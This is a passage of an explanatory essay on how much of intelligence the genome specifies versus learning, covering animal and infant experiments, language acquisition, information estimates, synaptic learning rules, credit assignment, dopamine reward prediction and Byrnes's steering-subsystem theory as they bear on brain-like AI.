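The heritability of adult intelligence is therefore probably between 0.3 and 0.6 in the populations that researchers have studied. The exact figure within this range hardly matters for the choice between copying a brain and discovering how it learns. A heritability of 0.5 does not mean that half of anyone's intelligence came from DNA. A gene that is identical in every human contributes nothing to heritability, even if nobody could learn without it. Neither does a condition that everyone in the study shares, such as hearing a language in infancy. A change in the environment can also have a large effect on a highly heritable trait. In many countries, average IQ scores rose by around three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

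### Fostered mice and rewired ferrets

To find out what develops without a particular experience, researchers have to withhold that experience or replace it with another. Zador describes a simple example in deer mice, whose closely related species dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. When mothers of one species raise pups of another, the pups still grow up to dig burrows like their biological parents', so the difference between the species does not come from parenting.

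The genetic difference may be quite small. In 2013, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra crossed two species of mouse, one that digs a long burrow with an escape tunnel and one that digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. They traced the difference in length to at least three regions of the genome and the escape tunnel to one. These regions need not contain a plan of a burrow. Both species already dig, and a few genes could lengthen the burrow just by making a mouse dig for longer.

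A more drastic experiment tested how much of the cortex's specialisation depends on its input. In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported on ferrets that had undergone surgery soon after birth to remove the usual input to the auditory thalamus on one side of the brain. The auditory thalamus relays signals to the auditory cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex on that side received signals from the eyes.

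The researchers then trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a reward when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the light appeared only in the part of the visual field served by the normal half of the brain. When the researchers moved it to a part that only the rewired pathway served, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light, apparently using their auditory cortex to see. They could also tell striped patterns apart with it, though not as finely as with a normal visual pathway.

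This is some of the best evidence that different areas of cortex use similar learning principles, which would make those principles easier to find. But it does not show that the cortex starts out blank. The ferrets' poorer acuity suggests that auditory cortex is less suited to vision, and in related experiments its map of visual features was less orderly than in normal visual cortex. The retina had also developed normally, so it supplied an ordered signal. Some of the reorganisation may have happened before the ferrets opened their eyes, driven by spontaneous waves of activity in the retina. So although the experiment separates the effects of input from those of location in the brain, it does not show how much of the reorganisation came from seeing rather than growth.

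### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two studies of monkeys appear to conflict on whether face perception is innate. Sugita (2008) raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months with human carers who wore masks, so the monkeys never saw a face. When he first showed them photographs, the monkeys looked longer at faces than at other objects and could tell similar faces apart. He then let some of them see only human faces for a month, and others only monkey faces. They became good at recognising faces of the species they had seen and poor at recognising faces of the other species.

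Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also raised macaques with masked carers, but scanned the animals' brains. Normal macaques develop patches in the temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. The three monkeys raised without seeing faces had no such patches, although they did have areas that responded to hands and other familiar things.

Both results can hold, because a preference for faces does not require a specialised area of cortex. A crude built-in template, such as two dark spots above a third, would be enough to draw an infant's gaze. In an ordinary upbringing the infant would then spend many hours looking at faces, and that experience could form the patches. Without faces to look at, the infant would keep the template but never develop the patches. This would require the genome to store very little. Zador describes a similar division of labour in the rat hippocampus,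 which has an innate tendency to make maps of space but has to learn each map. Rat pups form a map the first time they explore an open area.

The studies conflict on one point. Arcaro's deprived monkeys did not look preferentially at faces, and they looked a lot at hands. This is possibly because Sugita compared faces with objects the monkeys had no particular reason to care about, whereas Arcaro's pictures included hands, which had fed the monkeys all their lives. A weak innate preference for faces could show up in Sugita's comparison but not in Arcaro's. Both experiments used few animals, so this remains a guess.

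### What infants start with

Researchers cannot ethically raise a child without exposure to faces, so most of the evidence about humans comes from testing very young infants. Newborns turn their heads to follow face-like patterns within about an hour of birth. They also prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's, but they have already heard her voice in the womb for weeks. An ability present at birth therefore isn't necessarily innate. Innate traits can also appear years after birth, as beard growth does.

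The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues argue that infants start with several systems of "core knowledge", which represent objects, the actions of agents, approximate number and the geometry of space. For example, Izard and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 syllables and then showed them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The infants looked longer when the number of shapes matched the number of syllables. They were about two days old, so the result is hard to explain by learning.

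Most other evidence for core knowledge comes from infants several months old, who look longer at apparently impossible events, such as one solid object passing through another. By that age they have seen many objects, so they may have learned what to expect, and researchers disagree about what a long look means. In addition, when dozens of laboratories in the ManyBabies project tried to replicate an earlier finding that infants prefer characters who help others, they found no such preference.

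Animal experiments can rule out learning more firmly. Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011) controlled what newly hatched chicks had seen, then hid an object they had become attached to. The chicks searched behind a screen that was the right size or angle to conceal the object and ignored one that was not. If a bird can inherit an expectation that hidden objects still exist and take up space, a human infant could too. Builders of brain-like AI might therefore need to supply a few such starting assumptions as well as a learning rule.

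### The argument about grammar

The fiercest dispute over innate knowledge has been about language. *Written Language Acquisition Is Both Shaped by and Has an Impact* traces the idea of a natural instinct for language back to Darwin, who thought it needed only time, exposure and interaction to develop. Noam Chomsky called this inherited capacity the "language acquisition device". His main argument for it, the poverty of the stimulus, is that the sentences children hear fit many grammars, yet children end up with the same one.

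Chomsky's standard example is how English speakers form questions. To turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, they move the second "is" to the front to get "Is the man who is tall happy?" A child who had heard only simple questions, such as "Is the man happy?", could just as well conclude that the first "is" should move. That rule would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" Chomsky argued that children rarely, if ever, hear a sentence that shows which rule is right. In 1987 Crain and Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask a doll such questions. The children made various mistakes, but none of those mistakes came from moving the first "is" in this way.

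Critics have attacked the argument at several points. Pullum and Scholz (2002) searched collections of text and found that the supposedly missing sentences were not so rare, though many of their examples came from writing for adults. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) showed that a child might not need those sentences. They used a statistical model to test how well different grammars accounted for a sample of speech to children. Some grammars had nested phrases, while simpler ones treated sentences as strings of words. The grammars with nested phrases scored higher because they described the whole sample more compactly, even though it contained no questions of the critical kind. But the researchers had supplied both kinds of grammar in advance. A child would still need to be able to represent nested phrases and to prefer compact explanations, although neither of these has to be specific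 to language.

Another reply is that languages have adapted to the people who learn them. People can remember only about four to seven unrelated items in a row, so they have to group sounds and words into larger chunks. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* tested whether this limit could shape a language over time. The first participant memorised a set of sequences, and each later participant memorised what the previous one had recalled. Along the chain, the sequences came to share more and more reusable parts, much as sentences do. On this view, children guess the right grammar so often partly because earlier generations of children dropped whatever was hard to guess.

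Deaf children in Nicaragua provide evidence that language depends on both innate ability and learning from others. Starting in the late 1970s, new schools brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. The children created one, and younger pupils made its grammar more regular, so children can add structure that was missing from the language they were exposed to. But deaf children who grow up alone among hearing people usually invent only a limited set of home signs, so the full language needed a community and more than one generation.

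Children probably inherit strong tendencies that guide language learning, but nobody has yet established how many of them are specific to language. This matters for brain-like AI because a builder needs the general learning principles anyway, and those would include any tendencies that aren't specific to language. An inherited grammar would be an additional thing to discover.

### When experience is missing

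Children who miss out on normal care show how much development depends on it. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, researchers randomly assigned half of 136 young children living in Romanian institutions to foster families. At age four and a half, the children assigned to stay in institutions had an average IQ of about 73, compared with about 81 for those assigned to foster care and about 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. Children placed in foster care before age two tended to do better than those placed later.

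The eight-point difference is strong evidence that care affects intelligence, because the assignment was random. The larger gap with other local children is harder to interpret, because the children's health before birth or their parents' circumstances may also have differed. Deaf people who aren't exposed to any full language until late childhood provide more specific evidence. Even after decades of signing, they are on average worse at grammar than people who signed from birth.

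These studies show that certain experiences are necessary, but not how much information they supply. A child also needs oxygen to develop normal intelligence, but learns nothing from it. Affectionate care might work partly in this way, by keeping stress low enough for the brain to develop. Hearing a language must also supply information, because a child can't inherit the knowledge that the local word for a dog is "dog".

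### Knowledge kept outside the brain

Most adult knowledge comes from other people rather than from individual experience. People learn arithmetic and cooking from others, who learned from others in turn, and the total has grown over many generations. Culture is thus a third store of information, and it holds more than a genome or a single lifetime could have supplied.

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tasks about space, quantity and cause, but far better on social tasks, such as copying a solution that someone had shown them. Children may therefore inherit a talent for learning from other people more than a better understanding of the physical world. However, the experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage.

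Inherited and cultural abilities can combine, as they do in arithmetic. The Mundurukú, a people in the Brazilian Amazon, have no fixed words for numbers above about five. In 2004 Pica and colleagues found that Mundurukú adults could compare large groups of dots nearly as well as French adults, but were poor at exact subtraction with more than four or five dots. People seem to inherit a sense of approximate number, but exact arithmetic depends on a counting system that people have to invent and pass on.

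Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read, so evolution cannot have produced a brain area for reading. Yet literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds strongly to written words, and it lies in nearly the same place in readers of English and Chinese. The patch probably forms there because that region already has suitable connections to vision and language. An area's consistent location is therefore weak evidence that its function is innate, which fits the absence of face patches in Arcaro's monkeys.

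### How many bits does a person learn?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known calculation in an online discussion in 2014. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, so

10¹⁴ synapses / 10⁹ seconds = 10⁵ synapses per second.

If experience sets the strength of every synapse, it must supply about 100,000 values every second. Teachers and rewards cannot provide nearly that many, so Hinton concluded that most learning must be unsupervised, meaning that the brain finds patterns in what it sees, hears and feels without being told the right answer.

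The arithmetic is correct, and a lifespan of 80 years would lower the result only to about 40,000. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that experience determines every synapse separately. Chance and inherited growth rules set many synapses, and some may not need any particular value. The calculation therefore shows how much experience the brain would need under that assumption, not how much a person learns.

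The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986) started from memory tests instead. In one method, he calculated how many bits per picture a simple code would need to match people's accuracy at recognising pictures they had seen before. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reports that all his methods gave a total of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. That is about one bit for each of Hinton's seconds. A critic objected to the estimate in 1988, and Landauer replied that he had measured how much people remember, not the capacity underlying it. The difference matters because recognising a picture takes only 10 to 14 bits by his method, but someone who can also describe the picture must have stored more.

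Mollica and Piantadosi made a similar estimate for a person's native language. They define what a learner has gained as the reduction in uncertainty about the language,

ΔH = H(before learning) − H(after learning),

and add up the results for five kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Best guess in bits | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words at 10 bits each |
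| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 40,000 words, each with 300 dimensions at 1 bit |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 2 bits per word, from an experiment with 251 people |
| Grammar | 697 | Choosing the right structure for 111 varied sentences |

The total is about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes, with a range from 0.8 to 41 million bits. Spread over 18 years, this comes to almost 2,000 bits a day. Nearly all of it is in the meanings of words, where the estimate is least certain. That part of the estimate comes from treating a meaning as a small region in a space of possible meanings and calculating how much smaller it is than the whole space. Narrowing a bell curve from a standard deviation of R to one of r saves log₂(R/r) bits per dimension, but the formula seems to count only half of that. Correcting it would double the best guess to about 3 megabytes, which is a small change for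 an estimate this rough.

Even if all the concepts were innate, a child would still have to learn which of 40,000 words goes with which of 40,000 concepts. There are 40,000! ways to pair them, so learning the right one takes log₂(40,000!), or about 550,000 bits. That is hundreds of times as much as the grammar, which would need only about one new bit every two or three days for five years. Choosing between the two possible structures of a three-word sentence, for example, takes one bit. But the grammar estimate assumes the child already knows that sentences consist of nested pairs of phrases, which is a large part of what Chomsky and his critics disagree about.

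*Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* gives a looser estimate of how much a person knows in total. It assumes that the everyday facts missing from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* roughly balance the facts in it that an average person does not know. The compressed encyclopaedia fits on two CDs, which hold about 1.3 gigabytes, or 10¹⁰ bits.

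The next table compares these figures with the genome's capacity, 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, and with the 8% of it that natural selection appears to preserve. The first row uses Bartol and colleagues' (2015) estimate that a synapse can store about 4.7 bits, which they based on the range of synapse sizes in rat hippocampus. The second row uses an older, lower figure cited by Mollica and Piantadosi.

| Quantity | Bits | Multiple of the whole genome | Multiple of the preserved 8% |
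|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 76,000 | 900,000 |
| Older estimate from synapses in the cortex | 10¹³ | 1,600 | 20,000 |
| General knowledge, from the encyclopaedia | About 10¹⁰ | 1.7 | 20 |
| Lasting memory, from Landauer's tests | 10⁹ | 0.16 | 2 |
| A native language | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 0.002 | 0.025 |

Experience and development add far more synaptic capacity than the genome could specify, but people's demonstrable knowledge may be split about evenly between what they learn and what they inherit. Synaptic capacity includes accidents of growth, any duplicate storage, and skills that Landauer's tests do not cover, such as recognising a friend's walk or balancing on a bicycle. His figure is better read as a minimum because it omits those skills. The genome's figure covers the whole body, not only the brain.

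The lower estimates favour the learning route, because most of the information they count is already in dictionaries, recordings and encyclopaedias. Memories of a person's own life exist almost nowhere outside that person's brain, and manuals and videos capture only part of an expert's practised skills. None of the estimates counts such skills separately, so it is still unclear how much a brain scan would add for human-level AI.

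## Which learning principles might the brain use, and how much of them is known?

A machine that learns as people do would need an architecture, an update rule and at least one objective. Anatomists have described the brain's architecture in some detail. Physiologists know several ways a single synapse changes, but not how the brain coordinates trillions of these changes so that the whole network gets better at something. Predicting reward is the only objective with strong experimental support, and most other proposals are still conjecture.

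### One cortical circuit or many?

Most of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, has six layers of cells with similar connections between them. In the 1970s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all areas of the cortex perform much the same computation and differ mainly in where their inputs come from. If this idea, known as cortical uniformity, is right, working out how one patch of cortex learns would explain most of how the rest learns.

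The rewired ferrets, whose auditory cortex came to process vision, are some of the best evidence that different parts of the cortex learn in the same way. People blind from an early age provide more, because their visual cortex responds when they read Braille. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, adds an anatomical argument in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026). Some parts of the cortex have only three layers, and the tissue changes gradually between them and the six-layered parts. Byrnes points out that nobody could turn one algorithm into an unrelated one in small steps while keeping the program useful at every step. An engineer can, however, gradually shrink part of a neural network to nothing and still have a network that learns. The argument is only suggestive, because tissue can change gradually in appearance while its function changes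 abruptly.

Areas of the cortex also differ in many ways. Glasser and colleagues (2016) distinguished 180 areas in each hemisphere. Layer thickness and neuron shape vary between areas, and the primary visual cortex of primates has extra layers. In 2014 Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued that the cortex may use many different elementary computations rather than one. Byrnes regards the differences as settings of a single algorithm, much as an engineer might give parts of one network different learning rates. His view is hard to refute because almost any difference could count as a setting. A fairer test would be how much a researcher who fully understood one area still had to discover about the next, but nobody fully understands any area yet.

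The brain's exact layout may not matter much for building a machine. Birds have no six-layered cortex, yet crows and parrots solve hard problems with a differently organised structure. Some people born without a cerebellum, which normally holds more than half the brain's neurons, live independently and hold down jobs.

### How a single synapse changes

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse strengthens when the neuron on one side helps to fire the neuron on the other. In its simplest form the rule is

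Δw = η x y,

where w is the strength of the synapse, x and y are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and η is a small number called the learning rate. Everything in the formula is available at the synapse itself. The rule is unstable on its own, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse again. If some other process keeps the neuron's total synaptic strength in check, the neuron comes to respond to inputs that tend to vary together.

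Timing matters too. In 1998 Bi and Poo made pairs of cultured rat neurons fire in a chosen order. Synapses strengthened if the sending neuron fired shortly before the receiving one and weakened if it fired shortly after. With Δt as the time from the first neuron's spike to the second's, a common description of this spike-timing-dependent plasticity is

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −A₋ e^(−|Δt|/τ) if Δt < 0.

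A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the largest change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds produces only 5%.

This cannot be the only rule, because animals often have to connect events that are seconds apart. In the hippocampus, a large electrical event in a neuron's dendrites can strengthen synapses that were active several seconds earlier, sometimes after happening only once. One neuron can also use two rules at once, according to PsyPost's *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which reach up towards the brain's surface, changed when neighbouring synapses were active together. Those on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, changed when their input coincided with the neuron's own firing. A builder looking for the brain's update rule should therefore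 expect to find several.

### The credit-assignment problem

None of these rules guarantees that a change will be useful. When a tennis player hits a serve into the net, some of her synapses contributed to the error and most did not. The credit-assignment problem is to work out which synapses should change, and in which direction. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks, and a chain of three units can show how.

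Suppose the first unit has an activity x of 1 and connects to the second with a weight w₁ of 0.5, so the second unit's activity h is 0.5. The second connects to the third with a weight w₂ of 2, so the output y is 1. The desired output is 2, which makes the error e = y − 2 = −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation gives

Δw₂ = −η e h = 0.05,  Δw₁ = −η e w₂ x = 0.2.

The weights become 2.05 and 0.7, and the output rises to about 1.44.

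A brain would have difficulty applying the formula for w₁ because it contains w₂. If w₂ had been −2, w₁ would have had to fall instead of rise. The right change at one synapse thus depends on the strength of a later synapse on a different cell, and axons do not carry that information backwards. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also alternates between a forward phase, which computes the output, and a backward phase, which computes the errors, whereas cortical neurons receive signals from both directions all the time. Errors can also be negative, and a neuron cannot directly represent a negative number by how many spikes it fires.

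A brain could instead broadcast a single signal M, for success or failure, and use it to scale a Hebbian rule:

Δw = η M x y.

Neuromodulators such as dopamine could carry M. This kind of learning works, but it is slow. If a thousand neurons vary independently, each accounts for roughly a thousandth of the variation in success, so it takes many attempts to find out which ones helped.

### Substitutes for backpropagation

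In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that errors could travel back through fixed random weights, a method called feedback alignment. In the example above, an arbitrary number b would replace w₂ in the formula for w₁. As the network trains, its forward weights gradually align with the random ones, and the feedback becomes useful. This removes the need for weight transport. But when Bartunov and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and several related methods on a large collection of photographs, all of them did much worse than backpropagation.

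Other proposals use the shape of the pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cortex. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near its cell body, while feedback from higher areas arrives mostly at its apical dendrites. The neuron could therefore keep the two separate without alternating between them. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* built this separation into a model in 2017, though it still relied on comparing two phases. The paper also suggested that assigning credit may be one of the main functions of the circuit repeated across the cortex.

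Later models differ in how the dendrite obtains its error. *Somatodendritic consistency check for temporal feature segmentation* describes a model by Sacramento and colleagues in which the error is the mismatch between a prediction from above and the signal from below. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* uses target propagation, in which feedback specifies the activity a neuron should have had. Feedback excites the dendrite, neighbouring inhibitory neurons suppress it, and the difference drives learning. In *Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (2026), feedback controls bursts of spikes, which change the synapses. Its simulated networks learned to recognise complex images and to earn rewards without separate phases.

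These models show several ways neurons could approximate backpropagation. They are weak evidence that real neurons do this, because theorists designed the models to approximate it.

A brain might also avoid most of the problem by learning in only a single layer, which is easy to train because each neuron's error depends only on its own output. Byrnes suggests that evolution often put a wide layer of random, fixed connections in front of a layer that learns. The fixed layer mixes its inputs in so many ways that some mixtures are useful by chance, and the next layer learns which ones to use. The cerebellum may work like this, with about 50 billion granule cells doing the mixing.

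### Teaching signals in a mouse's dendrites

Experimenters have had trouble testing any of these ideas because they rarely know what a given neuron contributes to a task. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by assigning neurons their roles. They connected a mouse's brain to a screen and chose two groups of four or five neurons in its cortex. Activity in one group turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned it away. The mouse received a reward when the pattern reached the target. All six mice improved over about two weeks, mainly by reducing activity in the group that turned the pattern away.

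The team used a microscope to compare activity in each neuron's apical dendrites with activity near its cell body. The two usually rose together, but the dendritic signal was sometimes stronger or weaker than the cell body's activity would predict. In the helpful neurons, the dendritic signal was relatively strong while the pattern was moving towards the target and relatively weak while it was moving away. In the unhelpful neurons, the reverse was true. A single broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike, so each group must have been receiving feedback suited to its role.

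To test whether the signals mattered, the team activated inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The difference between the groups disappeared, and the mice failed to learn. *Nature* published the study in February 2026. Its senior author, Mark Harnett, calls it the first biological evidence of such neuron-specific teaching in the cortex, according to MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*.

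The signals are faint. A program using the dendritic differences just before a trial ended could tell success from failure 57% of the time, against 50% by chance. The signals also followed changes in the error rather than the error itself, unlike those in standard backpropagation. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that the signals might be part of the brain's moment-to-moment computation rather than instructions for changing synapses. Activating the inhibitory neurons also made the recorded cells less active overall, which could have impaired learning by itself. The experiment makes purely broadcast learning less plausible in this part of the cortex, but it does not identify the rule that replaces it or the source of the signals.

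### Prediction as an objective

A system that predicts its own input needs no outside teacher, because the input that arrives a moment later is the correct answer. If x is the input and x̂ the prediction, the network changes its weights to reduce the error x − x̂. If Hinton is right that most of the brain's learning is unsupervised, the brain would need an objective like this.

In 1999 Rao and Ballard built a model of visual cortex based on a principle called predictive coding. Higher layers sent predictions down, and lower layers sent back only what the predictions had missed. After training on natural photographs, some of the model's units responded more to short lines than to long ones, as certain neurons in visual cortex do. Real neurons also tend to respond more strongly to surprising sights and sounds than to repeated ones. But fatigue can also weaken a neuron's response to repeated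 stimuli, and separating fatigue from prediction takes careful controls.

Adam Marblestone, who leads the research organisation Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at DeepMind, described a more flexible version of learning by prediction in a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. A language model predicts only the next word, but Marblestone speculates that an area of cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. One area could predict sights from sounds, and another could predict the body's own reflexes, such as a flinch or a faster heartbeat. He added that nobody knows whether the cortex does this, or whether it learns by anything like backpropagation.

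### Dopamine and the prediction of reward

Temporal-difference learning is a method for predicting reward. The learner keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation. When it moves to a new situation and receives a reward r, it calculates a prediction error,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

and then corrects its earlier estimate:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ.

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

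Suppose a monkey sees a light at unpredictable times and always gets juice worth 1 unit shortly afterwards. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let V start at 0. Because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on, the value of the situation before the light appears stays close to 0.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light appears | Error when juice is due | New value of the light |
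|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Next trial, with no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Wolfram Schultz's recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys showed the same pattern. At first the neurons fired when juice arrived. After training they fired at the cue that predicted the juice instead, and if the juice didn't come, they briefly fell silent at the time it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague pointed out the match with the formula in 1997. Later experiments in rats showed that stimulating dopamine neurons at the right moment can cause an animal to learn about a cue it would otherwise ignore, so the activity of these neurons plays a part in learning.

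Not all dopamine neurons fit the temporal-difference formula. In songbirds, some respond when a young bird sings a note closer to or further from its tutor's version, even without an external reward. They stop responding this way when the bird sings to a potential mate. Marblestone describes these findings in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, and adds that a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send different signals to different compartments of its memory centre. In 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice better fits a rule in which the animal looks back from a reward for its likely causes. Even if the temporal-difference account is right, it explains how an animal learns to predict reward but not why juice or a well-sung note is rewarding.

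### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists of the structures that "learn from scratch", meaning that their early outputs help the animal no more often than chance would. He thinks these structures make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The cortex and the striatum, a set of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, account for about 80%, and the cerebellum for about 10%. The steering subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem at its base, and works from birth.

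In this proposal, the genome supplies the cortex's learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates, so the newborn's mind is not a blank slate. A structure that learns from scratch can also produce innate behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird species that inherits the ability to judge whether a song is good but not the ability to sing one. Every bird would arrive at much the same song through trial and error, without hearing another bird.

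*Two subsystems*, another post in Byrnes's series, explains that steering is partly direct control. When a dark shape grows larger overhead, which usually means a bird of prey, a circuit in a mouse's brainstem makes the mouse run. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise that shape, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so, and so cannot wire them to the running circuit. The steering subsystem therefore needs simple senses of its own, and for vision it has the superior colliculus in the midbrain.

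The steering subsystem also sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. On this account, the cortex of a squirrel and that of a person can learn in similar ways but learn very different things, because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's brainstem rewards social approval.

Two kinds of evidence support the division. In a 2023 review that Byrnes cites, Blumberg and Adolph argue that the cortex does not control a baby's movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. The other evidence is that some wiring is random. Genetically identical flies, for example, have different connections in the part of the brain where they form odour memories. If a region's inputs are mixed at random, no other region can use them without learning what they mean. Byrnes relies most on how many facts he has explained by assuming the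 proposal is true. That should persuade others less, since a flexible theory can also explain a lot.

### How a genome could create a fear of spiders

In Byrnes's theory, a Thought Assessor is a circuit in the learning subsystem that learns to predict one particular reaction of the steering subsystem. Marblestone illustrates this with people who flinch when told there is a spider on their back, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a spider or the word for it.

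The genome needs to provide a crude detector for small dark things that move quickly towards the body, a flinch reflex connected to it, and a circuit that predicts flinching. Suppose that circuit receives signals xᵢ from many cortical neurons and adds them up with weights wᵢ to give a prediction p. After each event it compares p with what happened, F, which is 1 for a flinch and 0 for none:

Δwᵢ = η (F − p) xᵢ.

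A simple example uses two cortical signals, one for "spider" and one for "kitchen", which a child has already learned from experience. Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5.

| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Weight for "spider" afterwards | Weight for "kitchen" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs up the child's arm in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The child has breakfast in the kitchen | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
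| A spider runs up the child's arm in the garden | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Now a friend says there is a spider on the child's back. The words activate the "spider" neurons, and the prediction rises to 0.75 although the child hasn't seen a spider. The circuit's output goes to a fixed place in the steering subsystem, so the genome can attach a fear reaction and a negative reward to that output. Evolution has in effect found the spider neurons through whichever neurons help predict a flinch. If the child often hears the word and no spider follows, the same rule will reduce the prediction, much as phobias can fade with harmless exposure.

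Social feelings are harder to explain this way, because no cue as simple as a moving dark spot reveals that an admired colleague is disappointed. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that thinking about another person's feeling weakly and briefly activates the predictors for one's own, and that an innate circuit could then react to this activation. An envy circuit, for instance, might produce a negative reward when the activation indicates happiness but one is unhappy. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) develops the idea, but he calls it a sketch. In *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he told the Foresight Institute that he had no good answers about which reward functions lead to a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness.

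The predictors also have to adjust as the cortex changes. Byrnes explains imprinting in geese with a circuit that learns what the mother looks like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching and then stops learning. A reader commenting on *Symbol grounding* objected that the circuit's cortical inputs change as the animal learns, so a predictor that has stopped learning would slowly become less accurate. A goose may not need the circuit long enough for this to matter, but a parent's attachment to a growing child lasts for decades.

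### Objectives that switch on during development

AI researchers usually train a network on one mathematically simple objective. In the interview with Patel, Marblestone drew a broader conclusion from Byrnes's work, arguing that evolution may instead have put much of its complexity into the many objectives that he, Wayne and Kording had proposed in 2016. These objectives would switch on in different parts of the brain at different stages of development, and so act as a curriculum. Byrnes's theory adds a way for innate objectives to use learned concepts.

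A model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), described in Asterisk, shows how a curriculum can work. The model has an innate detector for one thing setting another in motion. Hands usually cause such motion, so the detector gives the model examples for learning to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn where someone is looking. An infant who can follow a gaze can learn from what adults attend to. Each step builds on the one before, so it needs only a small innate hint.

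This would fit easily into a small genome. Patel remarked that a reward function can be a single line of Python, so a thousand of them would take up little space. Marblestone also points to a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. The cortex repeats a smaller set of types. To connect particular neurons without learning, a genome needs a way to label them, and distinct cell types with distinct surface molecules would provide one.

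The atlas fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Those regions also control breathing, temperature, hormones and digestion, and they might need many cell types for that alone. Counting cell types does not show how many of them produce training signals.

### The case for specialised mechanisms

Other researchers doubt that any compact, general algorithm accounts for human intelligence. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Steven Pinker argued that the mind has many mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems, such as language and reasoning about other people. Marcus has long argued that learners need built-in ways of representing objects, space and abstract rules. Zador thinks that most of what animals do depends on innate wiring rather than on clever learning.

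The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby added that a purely general learner could not tell which outcomes count as success. Survival and reproduction don't work as training signals because they come too late for the individual to learn from. Byrnes and Marblestone agree, and in their account the steering subsystem is full of evolved, specialised machinery. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the cortex contains such machinery too.

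| Observation | Prediction if the cortex is a general learner | Prediction if it has many evolved mechanisms | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn behaviour | The brainstem and hypothalamus produce it | Some areas of cortex already contribute | Mostly the first, with some signs of the second |
| Unusual sensory input | Cortex learns to use it | Cortex uses it badly or not at all | Rewired ferrets could see, but less sharply |
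| Early brain damage | Other cortex takes over | Specific abilities never develop | Examples of both |
| Variety of cell types | Greatest outside the cortex | Considerable within it | Greatest outside the cortex |

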